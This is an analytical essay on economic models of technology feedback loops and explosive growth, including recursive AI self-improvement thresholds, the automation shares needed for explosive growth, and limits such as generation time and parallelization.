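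His working paper *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would do people as much good as making the economy about 100 times larger. Young's original model avoids this result because it assumes that adding researchers to one product soon achieves almost nothing. Trammell doubts that returns are really that low, but he finds some speed limit plausible, since perhaps no research team of any size could double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. He concludes that the growing number of products is probably not the main reason growth has not accelerated.

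That reading of the record seems more convincing, although Aghion and colleagues show that falling research productivity within products does not prove it. Cozzi (2023), in *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?*, still considered both possibilities open after three decades of theoretical and empirical work. The fax machine argument holds in either case, because a fixed boost does not make growth keep accelerating in either kind of model.

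### Do small boosts add up?

Besides the fax machine, researchers got photocopiers, spreadsheets, email and search engines. Enough gains of 0.1% each add up to a large one.

This objection is correct. Small boosts help sustain present growth, with new ones arriving long before the old ones have worn off. According to Jones, temporary gains such as more schooling have kept American growth above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. Such gains can look permanent because they fade so slowly, and Jones stressed in a lecture that an economy can take a very long time to adjust to a change. If the extra growth from a small boost halves every 22 years, a boost from 1980 would still have been adding about a quarter of its original extra growth in 2025.

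How large would the stream have to be? If tools make researchers more productive at a steady rate, that rate adds to the growth of research effort, and the long-run growth of technology with λ = 1 becomes

(growth in researchers + growth in their productivity from tools) ÷ β

With β = 3.1, tools must make researchers about 3.1% more productive every year, indefinitely, to add one percentage point to productivity growth. That is equivalent to 31 inventions the size of Shulman's fax machine each year. Growth would also rise slowly, taking about 18 years to go from 1% a year to 1.5%, on its way to 2%.

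For productivity to grow by 30% a year, effective research effort would have to grow by 93% a year, which with continuous compounding is about 2.5-fold every year and about 11,000-fold over a decade. But the 30% threshold for explosive growth applies to output, which can grow somewhat faster than productivity because a more productive economy also accumulates more machines. If capital earns a third of all income, productivity growth of 20% a year would be enough, though research effort would still have to increase about 1.9-fold every year.

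Small tools could hardly supply this, because many of them speed up the same tasks. Email and the fax machine, for example, did much the same job, and together they could save no more than the time researchers spent sending documents. Gains of 3.1% a year make researchers about 2.5 times as productive after thirty years. If those gains came only from doing existing tasks faster, the tools would by then have taken over at least 60% of the original work. To sustain 30% productivity growth with a constant number of researchers, tools would have to take over that much of the work in the first year, 60% of the remaining work in the second, and so on. A series of unrelated office products won't keep that up, but a technology that helps research more as it improves might.

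## When a technology speeds up its own improvement

If the feedback loop between a product and its maker's research has strength R, a first improvement of 0.01% comes back as a further improvement R times as large, and that one comes back R times as large again. The total is

0.01% × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …)

If R is below one, the total gain is the first gain multiplied by 1/(1−R). An R of 0.5 doubles the first gain, an R of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and an R of 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred. If R is one or more, the total has no limit.

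Early on, it is hard to tell whether a loop's R is above or below one. If the first round adds 0.01%, the total gain after five rounds is 0.041% with R = 0.9 and 0.061% with R = 1.1. After fifty rounds, the totals are 0.1% and almost 12%.

The series gives the size of the total but not how long it takes to arrive, and a single round can take decades.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

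For a technology that helps its own research, R is the product of two elasticities. Let ε (epsilon) be the elasticity of effective research effort to the technology, so that a 1% better technology adds ε percent to the effort behind it. The other elasticity is r, the return to research. A 1% improvement therefore leads to a further improvement of r × ε percent, and the loop sustains itself if

r × ε > 1

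The equation for new ideas gives the same result. With a fixed staff, only technology changes effective effort L, so L is proportional to A^ε. Technology's growth rate, L^λ A^(−β), is then proportional to A^(λε−β). If λε is larger than β, the exponent is positive and every advance makes growth faster. Dividing λε > β by β gives r × ε > 1.

A loop below the threshold still raises the technology's growth rate. If the number of researchers grows by n percent a year, the technology's long-run growth rate is r × n without the loop and r × n / (1 − r × ε) with it. The loop therefore multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − R), the same factor as in the series. A loop with R = 0.5 doubles the growth rate for as long as the research staff keeps growing, but growth does not accelerate indefinitely.

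Suppose that each doubling of the fax machine's quality adds 0.1% to its maker's research. Then 2^ε = 1.001, so ε is about 0.0014. Even if fax machines were as easy to improve as computer chips, with r = 5, the loop strength would be only 0.007, and the loop would enlarge any initial gain by 0.7%. With an ε this small, r would have to be about 700 to pass the threshold.

The condition also shows how much help a technology must give for any value of r. At the threshold ε equals 1/r, so each doubling of the technology must multiply research productivity by 2^(1/r):

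| Return to research, r | Boost that each doubling must add | Research productivity after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (computer chips) | 15% | 4 times the original |
| 1.9 | 44% | 38 times |
| 1.2 | 78% | 320 times |
| 1 | 100% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.32 (the United States economy) | 770% | 2.6 billion times |

In the bottom row, every doubling would have to make researchers nearly nine times as productive, which few tools could do even once. In the top row, the required gain is only 15%, but it must be repeated with each doubling. A tool that only speeds up existing tasks must take over at least three quarters of the original work to make researchers four times as productive, and at least 99.9% to make them a thousand times as productive. So for the loop to sustain itself for long, the technology must either take over nearly all of the research or find new ways of doing it.

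### Chips designed by the computers they run

In his interview with Patel, Shulman used the history of chips to argue that AI could meet such a condition. Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, a dollar came to buy about a million times as much computing. That is 20 doublings, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, which fits the r of 5 in the table.

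Humans supplied that extra labour, and better chips did little to increase their number. Shulman asked what would happen if AI programs replaced the scientists and engineers. Each doubling of computing would then double the number of artificial researchers, while the next doubling would need only about 15% more effort than the last, so ε would be at least 1 and the loop strength about 5.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, each doubling then takes 57% as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes about 14 months, the third 8 months and the tenth five days. All the doublings together take 4.7 years. This assumes that nothing else holds the work up. Shulman added that any other necessary input would eventually become a bottleneck, and he expected AI to speed up software before hardware. Better software can run at once on the chips that companies already own, whereas a better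 chip design requires factories to make new chips.

### The size of a boost and its rise

A technology has an ε of zero if it doubles research productivity and its later versions give no larger boost. With r = 1.2 and a fixed staff, this one-time boost eventually makes the technology 2.3 times as good as it would have been, and has no further effect. A technology that at first adds only 1% to research productivity, but multiplies that productivity by 1.8 each time the technology becomes twice as good, would pass the threshold at the same r and would soon help research more than the first.

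Surveys measure how much faster researchers work with AI. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the condition depends instead on how much extra research effort one more unit of AI capability brings. They split ε into the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities and the effect of higher capabilities on research effort. The scale used to measure capabilities does not matter, because it cancels when the two effects are multiplied.

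So is Shulman's boost of 50 to 100% enough? It depends on how the boost would grow. Suppose human and artificial researchers do the same kind of work, their contributions simply add up, and a 1% better technology gets 1% more work out of the machines. Total effort then rises by 1% times the machines' share of it, so ε equals that share. If the boost is b, the share is b/(1+b), and the loop needs an r above (1+b)/b:

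| Boost from the machines | Their share of all research effort, ε | The loop sustains itself if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| 10% | 9% | 11 |
| 25% | 20% | 5 |
| 50% | 33% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 200% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 500% | 83% | 1.2 |

Shulman's range of 50 to 100% would be more than enough for a technology as easy to improve as chips, which would need a boost of only 25%. With r = 1.9 the boost must reach about 111%, slightly above his range. With r = 1.2 it must reach 500%, and with r = 1 or less no boost is enough on these assumptions. The range is therefore a reasonable guide if r is between 2 and 3, but there is nothing special about the point where machines contribute as much as people.

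Shulman also expected the boost to grow from 100% to 200%, which is what the simple model predicts when the technology doubles, because the machines' contribution doubles and the humans' stays the same. Total effort then rises from two units to three, or by 50%. That is more than the 44% needed at r = 1.9 but less than the 78% needed at r = 1.2. At r = 1.2, growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power would have to improve the technology further before the loop could sustain itself.

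The simple model may understate ε. Shulman noted that a company can use extra computing power to train more capable AIs as well as to run more copies of existing ones. If a doubling of the technology multiplied the machines' contribution by 2.8 instead of 2, ε would be 1.5 times their share. A 100% boost would then be enough for the loop to sustain itself at any r above 1.33. Once machines did nearly all the research, the loop could sustain itself even with r somewhat below one.

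It may also overstate ε, because it lets machines replace people at any task. The opposite case is a tool that speeds up half of its own developers' work and can never speed up the rest. Let the tool's speed be the technology, with r = 5 and λ = 1. At first ε is 0.5, so the loop strength is 2.5 and progress accelerates even with a fixed staff. But as the tool improves, the half it speeds up takes a smaller share of the developers' time. When the tool is four times as fast as at the start, that share is only a fifth, so ε has fallen to 0.2 and the loop strength to 1. Research productivity is then 60% higher than at the start, and the tool's rate of improvement peaks at about a fifth above its initial rate. By the time the tool is about 26 times as fast, its rate of improvement has fallen back to the initial rate, even though research productivity is 93% higher than at the start.

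Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to have some, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If two processes are both necessary and AI reduces the computation needed for only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the computation. A spurt can also end because there is little room for improvement. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double that use.

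Whether a boost leads to explosive growth depends on how the technology's share of research changes as it improves. The share rises towards 100% in the table above, but falls towards zero for the tool limited to half the work. A fax machine is also a limited tool, and its share is tiny from the start.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists judge whether a disease will spread by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar number for AI development:

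R = χa / σ

- **a** is the recursive gain: how strongly an increase in AI capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- **χ** (chi) is the fraction of that gain, between zero and one, that survives testing, review, training and release and so reaches the next system.
- **σ** (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability advances.

Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks. On that scale, σ corresponds to β and χa equals λ × ε, so his number equals r × ε. He also adds χ, which usefully separates how much an AI could help from how much of that help takes effect.

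Suppose that a 1% better AI could speed up research by 0.8%, that half of this help survives (χ = 0.5), and that each 1% advance slows further progress by 0.5%. Then R is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the company improves its testing so that three quarters of the help survives, R rises to 1.2 with no change in the AI itself. People can stay involved throughout, since χ is high whenever they check and use the machines' work efficiently, while a fully autonomous system can have a low χ if most of its ideas fail their tests.

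#### Fast progress without self-amplification

In Burtsev's basic model, more money, computing power or staff speeds up progress but does not change R, because it brings both the gains from feedback and the harder problems sooner by the same factor. Chips, for example, improved quickly for decades mainly because the industry kept hiring more researchers. A steep rise in AI capability is therefore weak evidence that AI is driving its own improvement. Burtsev allows that extra computing power may also raise R indirectly, for instance by letting a company test more AI-generated ideas.

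#### Why the crossing is hard to see

An AI can only help research after its developers have trained, tested and released it. Let τ (tau) be the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research, and v the speed of progress. When R is near one, a small lead over the old path grows at a yearly rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

The rate is zero at R = 1 and rises smoothly from there, so it is still small when R is just above 1. At the start of Burtsev's scenarios, v is 1/24 per year, σ is 2 and τ is half a year. If R were 1.2 with those values, a small lead would take more than 40 years to double.

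More resources shorten that time, but however fast research becomes, the lead cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where ln is the natural logarithm and τ is the delay. With R = 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. A company can raise this limit only by increasing R or shortening the time between one system and the next.

#### How amplification ends

If β and ε are constant, a loop that passes the threshold stays above it. Burtsev instead assumes that each approach to AI has a limit, and that σ rises towards infinity as capability nears that limit. R must then eventually fall below one, however strong the feedback was.

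His scenarios set the present at 0 and the limit at 1. They put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning far better performance on the same tasks, at 0.8. Only the recursive gain differs between them. The highest R in each case follows from his formula:

| Recursive gain, a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
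|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The years are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the first row to put AGI in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. Nobody has measured the other values, so Burtsev chose them to produce different kinds of growth. The differences between rows are more informative. Even when R never exceeds 0.18, feedback brings ASI forward by 22 years. With a gain of 3, R is above one only while capability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30. Amplification therefore ends well before AGI, yet both milestones still arrive much earlier than without feedback.

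A loop can therefore matter a great deal even with R below one, if it runs for decades, while a loop with R above one can end before anyone is sure that it began. The fixed limit is the most doubtful part of the model. Burtsev himself expects that new methods could extend it, which would raise R at once and could start another episode. But the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe end without any overall limit on AI, so a temporary explosion is possible without his assumption.

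Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another, and Davidson and colleagues consider several research sectors. In both models, feedback loops that are each too weak to pass the threshold alone can pass it together.

### How fast the rounds can go

In the chip example, the tenth doubling took five days. No one could design, make and install a new generation of chips in that time. The equations allow such a fast doubling because they treat improvement as continuous, so each small gain immediately speeds up further improvement.

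Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces the continuous process with separate rounds. The time one round takes is the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can then grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite by a given date. For capability to become infinite, the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

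Ord compares two loops to show how much depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter. In the first, each round multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its current level, and the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time. Capability grows extraordinarily fast but stays finite at every date, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n to capability but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. These times have a finite sum but the gains do not, so capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord considers it very unlikely that the time a real round takes could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some steps, such as rewriting the software around an AI model, may take seconds, but Ord expects repeated gains from any one such step to run out quickly.

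This weakens the case for a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a certain date. It weakens the case for explosive growth in the strict sense much less, since growth can keep speeding up without ever reaching infinity. Ord sketches a path on which progress starts at the pace set by human researchers and speeds up as machines shorten each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a fast but constant rate, so the explosive part is a transition between two rates of exponential growth. Growth finally slows as capability nears its own limit.

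Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. The condition r × ε > 1 avoids this problem only if A is a definite quantity, such as calculations per dollar, and r and ε both refer to it.

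Another limit is how much research can be done in parallel. The equation for new ideas assumes that doubling the number of effective researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, 2^λ, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and some of the calculations in a training run must happen in order. A million AI researchers would also need different plans and a way to combine their findings, or they would mostly repeat each other's work.

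In Trammell's model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and coordinating their work. If this coordination technology improves at least as fast as the research force grows, the usual condition for an explosion applies. If it improves more slowly than the research force but faster than the technology under study, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely, even when the loop passes the r × ε test.

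Past data are little help here, because the number of researchers has grown slowly enough that a shortage of them was probably the main constraint. AI researchers may also be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but there would still be a ceiling. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping and how far better coordination tools can raise that size.

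## Loops that run through many industries

Fax machines do little for research on fax machines, but they help people design computer chips, and better chips help people design fax machines. A modern economy has thousands of links like these. Even if each link is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, all of them together might be strong enough. Davidson and colleagues used a model in which research in each industry can help research in the others to work out when the combined links would sustain an acceleration.

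### Two technologies that help each other

Their simplest case has two technologies, each with a fixed research staff. Each technology gets harder to improve as it advances, at a rate given by its own β. Each also speeds up research on the other. Call the percentage by which a 1% improvement in one speeds up progress in the other its spillover. Growth becomes explosive only if

spillover of A on B × spillover of B on A > β of A × β of B

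Suppose a one-time improvement makes chips 1% better, and this speeds up software research by 0.5%. Software then moves ahead of its old path until the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the boost. If β for software is 1, software ends up 0.5% better than it would have been. Better software speeds up chip research in the same way. If that spillover is also 0.5 and β for chips is also 1, chips gain another 0.25%. The loop strength is 0.25, which is below 1, so the effect dies away.

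Because the spillovers multiply, a strong link can make up for a weak one. Spillovers of 4 and 0.3, for example, would give a loop strength of 1.2. But if better chips did nothing for programmers, the loop strength would be zero, however much better software helped chip designers.

Fax machines would not produce explosive growth even in a loop with chips. Shulman's example implies that a 1% improvement in fax machines speeds up chip research by 0.001%. Even if a 1% improvement in chips sped up fax research by 1%, the loop strength would be only 0.005, given a β of 0.2 for chips and 1 for fax machines.

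### Adding up the weak links

For more than two technologies, the rule uses a matrix, which is a table of how much a 1% improvement in each industry eventually improves every other industry. The table can be used to calculate what any initial set of improvements leads to, then what those improvements lead to, and so on. In the long run, each round is on average a fixed multiple of the one before. That multiple is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and growth is explosive if it is above one.

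Weak links can pass this test if there are enough of them. Suppose a 1% improvement in any industry eventually makes each of the others 0.1% better. Two such industries on their own have a loop strength of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But in a group of twelve, every industry gets help from eleven others, so a 1% improvement across the group leads to a further 1.1%, and each later round is larger still.

So the total of the links matters, and a laboratory's budget limits that total. A small improvement in something a laboratory buys adds to its research in proportion to that item's share of costs. In American companies' research, equipment and buildings make up about 7% of costs and materials about 5%. If all of these became 1% better, researchers would get about 0.12% more done, and with β = 3.1 technology would eventually be about 0.04% better. That 0.12% is the combined effect of thousands of products,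 including fax machines and photocopiers. Even in a field as easy to improve as chips, with β = 0.2, the loop strength would be only 0.6 if all the laboratories' equipment and materials improved as fast as the chips.

Most of the rest of the budget is pay. Better products can make researchers more effective, but no industry manufactures researchers.

### Output that buys more research

Technology can also help research by making the economy richer. A richer economy can afford more laboratories and computers, even if they are no better than the old ones.

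Suppose technology becomes 1% better and output rises by 1%. If people invest a constant share of output, the capital stock grows too, which raises output again. Davidson and colleagues' numbers imply that 1% more capital adds 0.4% to output. The gains in output add up as 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, so output and capital both end up about 1.67% higher. If 1% more capital adds 0.1% to research, research rises by 0.17%. With β = 3.1, that makes technology another 0.05% better.

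The two-technology rule gives the same answer with capital in place of the second technology. The diminishing returns multiply to 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86, where 0.6 is the rate at which extra capital loses its effect (1 minus 0.4). The spillovers multiply to only 0.1, so today's economic loop would have to be almost 19 times as strong to produce explosive growth.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same kind of loop can run through a single company. An AI developer with better models earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data for the next models. They think this is clearly happening already, and it could speed up AI progress long before the effect shows up in national statistics. The loop is probably weaker for the industry as a whole than for its fastest-growing company, because one company can usually buy more chips without raising their price much, but the price rises if every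 company tries at once.

Even without better algorithms, more capable AI could raise economic output, which would pay for more computing power to train AI, making it more capable again. But Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger economic loops to be slower than the loop inside AI research, and they leave them out when they put numbers on their model. Including them would require estimates of five more elasticities, such as how much economic output responds to AI capabilities.

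#### If research used more capital

The 0.1 in this calculation could rise. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) asked what would happen if all research came to depend on computing power as much as research with deep learning does. Deep learning, the basis of modern AI, trains large neural networks.

One study covered 136 experiments in two areas of computer vision, classifying images and finding objects in them. It estimated how much progress depended on computing power and how much on the researchers' skill, inferred from their publication records. With both areas combined, 1% more computing power was associated with 0.15 to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human skill with 0.28 to 0.30%. These estimates, and separate ones for each area, imply that an efficient laboratory would spend 29 to 44% of its budget on computing. By comparison, capital's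 share of research spending in American academic science and engineering is mostly between 3 and 20%.

Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that if all research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, American productivity growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% since 1948. The increase would be permanent, because faster growth pays for more computers, which sustain the faster growth. But growth would not be explosive. In their model, with the other values unchanged, that would happen only if capital's share of research costs passed about 56%.

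Even this result depends on a favourable assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find, equivalent to β = 0.5 in the notation used here. With a capital elasticity of 0.2, the feedback through capital then multiplies growth by about 1.7, compared with only 1.07 if β were 3.1. Two areas of computer vision are also a narrow basis for a forecast about all of science, especially since computers can run computer vision experiments from start to finish but can't run a drug trial without patients.

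### Tools and automated workers

The supply of labour limits all these loops. As Trammell and Korinek explain, the stock of capital grows with output, but the supply of labour does not. An economy that doubles in size can buy twice as many fax machines, but giving each researcher a second one doesn't help them get more done.

A better tool raises each worker's output, but it doesn't let the number of workers grow with the economy. Automating a task removes that limit for the task, because machines can do it without people. When output doubles, the economy can buy twice as many of these machines and get twice as much of the task done.

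In his 2021 report on explosive growth, Davidson describes labour as able to accumulate, along with capital and technology, over most of the last 10,000 years. More output fed more people, and more people produced more output and more ideas. This loop broke with the demographic transition, when richer societies began to have fewer children. Machines that do people's work would restore it, because more output could again be used to produce more labour.

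In the extreme case, machines can do all the work of making things, including more machines. If each machine can build one more every year, the number of machines doubles every year without any new technology. If better technology also lets each machine build more, growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's example, a stock of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

Davidson and colleagues focus more on partial automation. In their basic model, if machines take over 13% of the tasks in a laboratory, each 1% increase in the number of machines raises the laboratory's output by 0.13%, however many machines there already are. The laboratory would get about 1.8 times as much done with 100 times as many machines, and six times as much with a million times as many.

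Automating 13% of tasks is different from raising productivity by 13%. A tool that makes every researcher 13% more productive delivers its full gain immediately. Automating 13% of tasks may bring no gain at first, if the machines cost as much as the people they replace, but the gain grows as machines become cheaper and more numerous. So if a survey finds that programmers work 13% faster with AI, it doesn't follow that machines have taken over 13% of programming.

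### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues measure the AI workforce by the amount of work it can do. That depends on how much money has gone into computers, how much computing each dollar buys and how efficiently the software uses it. The economy can therefore get more AI workers by investing more, by designing better chips or by writing better software. Their condition for explosive growth combines all three:

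f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A / (1 − α) > 1

- **f** is the share of tasks that machines do: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in chip research (H for hardware) and f_A in research on all other technology.
- **r** is the return to research in each field, as before.
- **α** (alpha) is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, here 0.4.

Each term measures one way in which 1% more AI workers lead to still more of them. In production, they raise output, and after reinvestment the economy has f_Y percent more capital, including computers. In software research, they add f_S percent to research effort, which eventually improves software enough to run f_S × r_S percent more AI workers on the same computers. Chip research works the same way. Research on everything else makes the economy more productive, and reinvestment multiplies this gain by 1/(1 − α).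 If the four terms add up to more than one, 1% more AI workers eventually lead to more than another 1%.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short article about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the test in terms of money. Growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

The returns are estimates from past research, including Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips and for the whole economy. The return is 1 for software and 5 for chips. For all other research it is 0.32, which becomes 0.53 after dividing by 0.6. The table shows how much automation each sector would need on its own, and what each would contribute if machines did about 13% of the tasks in every sector.

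| Where machines replace people | Weight in the condition | Share of tasks needed if only this sector automates | Contribution at 13.3% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | 1 | 100% | 0.13 |
| Software research | 1 | 100% | 0.13 |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% | 0.66 |
| All other research | 0.53 | Not enough even at 100% | 0.07 |
| All four together | 7.53 | 13% | 1.0 |

Chip research accounts for about two thirds of the total. Automating a given share of it contributes five times as much to explosive growth as automating the same share of production, and more than nine times as much as automating the same share of general research. Its effect is larger because the return to chip research is high.

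General research alone can't reach the threshold. Trammell and Korinek come to the same conclusion with a slightly different model, in which production still depends on human labour. In their model, fully automating research raises long-run technology growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate. That would be a large change, but growth would still die out if the population stayed constant.

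At 13% automation, no sector's loop comes close to passing the threshold alone, and even chip research is a third short. The sectors pass it together because they all add to the same AI workforce, which in turn helps all of them.

Suppose fax machines counted as automated workers and did 0.2% of the tasks in every sector, the share of time that document handling took in the earlier example. The four terms would then add up to about 0.015. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that adding more fax machines would keep raising output.

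Below the threshold, growth rises slowly at first and then steeply as machines take on more tasks. According to Davidson and colleagues, machines would have to do about 8% of tasks to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and another five percentage points would make growth explosive. Someone who watched only growth rates might therefore see little change until the economy was most of the way to the threshold.

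### The six-year simulation

Passing the threshold says nothing about how soon growth becomes extraordinary. Close to the threshold, Davidson and colleagues note, it could take many decades.

They also simulated a case well above the threshold, in which machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Software contributes 1 to the condition, chip research 0.25, production 0.05 and other research about 0.03, for a total of 1.33. The simulation follows recent trends in AI, which was already progressing very fast. The article on the model reports that the world's stock of AI computing power had doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality had fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. From that starting point, output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years.

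Fully automating software research alone would bring the total to exactly one, the boundary between steady and explosive growth. Adding the 5% automation elsewhere would raise it clearly above one, and three quarters of that increase would come from chip research.

The equations break down at six years, a figure Davidson and colleagues offer as a rough illustration. Ord's argument about generation time is especially relevant here, because one round of this loop can include building a chip factory. Ord also points out that the model may be too conservative, because it treats AI progress as getting more work out of the same computers, with each AI worker about as able as a human. Developers could also use research to make the AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that brought larger gains.

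### Do the thresholds hold up?

The 13% figure depends most on how easily machines can make up for a shortage of human work. Davidson and colleagues use the standard Cobb-Douglas formula, in which 1% more of an input always raises output by the same percentage. Under that formula, the 87% of tasks that people still do can never completely stop extra machines from raising output. If human tasks were a stricter limit, each further increase in machines would add less than the last, and the 13% would shrink towards zero. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but find that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

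A little evidence supports the formula. Besiroglu and colleagues tested how easily computing power replaces human skill in their computer vision data, and the results clustered tightly around the Cobb-Douglas value. But their data cover 2012 to 2021, when computing power and human skill were both growing and people still did all the research, so they can't show what happens when machines outnumber people a million to one. A later attempt to measure whether computing power can replace labour in AI research was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

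The threshold is much higher in a model with stronger bottlenecks. *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The simulations allow for investors who are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and for workers who cannot move to other tasks when machines take over their own. Growth still becomes explosive, but only around the point where machines can do all economically valuable work. The gap between 13% and nearly 100% comes largely from different assumptions about the tasks left to humans. It seems safer to treat 13% as a level that would be enough under favourable conditions than as a prediction.

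#### Enough computers

The condition also assumes that machines actually do the tasks they can do, which takes a lot of computing power. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, so research could get a large new workforce quickly.

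Production would need many more virtual workers. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so doing 13% of their work would take about 450 million virtual workers and about 45 times as many chips of the same quality. Trammell and Korinek report that computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, a 45-fold increase would take between four and five years, even if nobody used the chips for anything else. Much production also needs robots, which the calculation leaves out. Until there are enough machines, people will keep doing some of the work that machines could do, and f will be lower than we would expect from AI's abilities.

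#### Enough investment

In the model, people invest a steady share of output as it grows. Trammell and Korinek considered whether saving might collapse as people became richer. Under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving would not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

A practical limit on how much a country can spend on computers comes sooner. In 2024, spending on information-processing equipment was less than 2% of American GDP, so it has room to grow. But if it grew 2.5-fold a year while the rest of the economy grew at its usual pace, it would take up about 20% of output after three years, nearly 40% after four and about 60% after five. No country could devote that much of its output to computers. Computing power can therefore keep growing at its recent rate for long only if chips keep getting cheaper or if AI raises output enough to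 pay for them. Anyone who runs a simulation from today's trends is in effect assuming that one of these will happen in time.

#### Returns estimated from history

The returns to research come from decades in which people did the research. Changing them has very unequal effects on the threshold for automation in all sectors:

| Change to the estimates | Share of tasks needed in all sectors |
|---|---|
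| None | 13% |
| Return to general research is 0.6, not 0.32 | 12.5% |
| Return to software research is 0.5, not 1 | 14% |
| Return to chip research is 2.5, not 5 | 20% |
| Return to chip research is 1, not 5 | 28% |

The value of 0.6 for general research comes from work by Ekerdt and Wu that Trammell and Korinek describe. As a larger share of the population has gone into research, the average researcher has probably become less able, which makes extra research look less productive than it is. AI would not have this problem, because a company can run many copies of its best model. But general research has such a small weight that nearly doubling its return barely changes the threshold.

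The estimate for chips matters far more, and it is open to doubt. Trammell and Korinek note that the return is 5 only if the chip industry got no help from research in other industries. It did get help from fields such as optics and chemistry. If half the progress in chips came from outside, the return to the industry's own research would be about 2.5.

Past returns may also be a poor guide to what copies of the same AI can do. Trammell observes that copies tend to share biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Today's AI researchers are much less diverse than human teams, though better training could eventually make them more diverse.

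The six-year scenario is less sensitive to chips than the 13% threshold is. Even if the return to chip research were 2.5, the four terms would add up to 1.2. The scenario depends much more on software. If the return to software research is less than about 0.67 and the other estimates are unchanged, the total falls below one, and growth speeds up but never becomes explosive.

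## What earlier technologies did to growth

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked readers of his blog what would persuade them to invest in UberTool, an imaginary company. UberTool would pick a set of tools that help improve one another, spend millions improving them and keep nearly all the results to itself. Once its costs had fallen far enough, it would enter and dominate most of the world's industries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts, which began a long argument between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over how fast an AI could improve itself.

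Hanson accepted that tools help to improve tools. Sometimes the links between them are short and strong, and a group of tools improves quickly in what he called a storm. Storms usually end soon, and by his count no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

### Engelbart's team

On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson said the closest real example of an UberTool he could name was the team of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building a set of computer tools that would make people better at thinking, including thinking about better tools. In 1968, after years of work, his team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first mouse most of them had seen. Engelbart never suggested that the team might take over the world, but Hanson thought the conditions for a runaway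 loop could hardly have been better.

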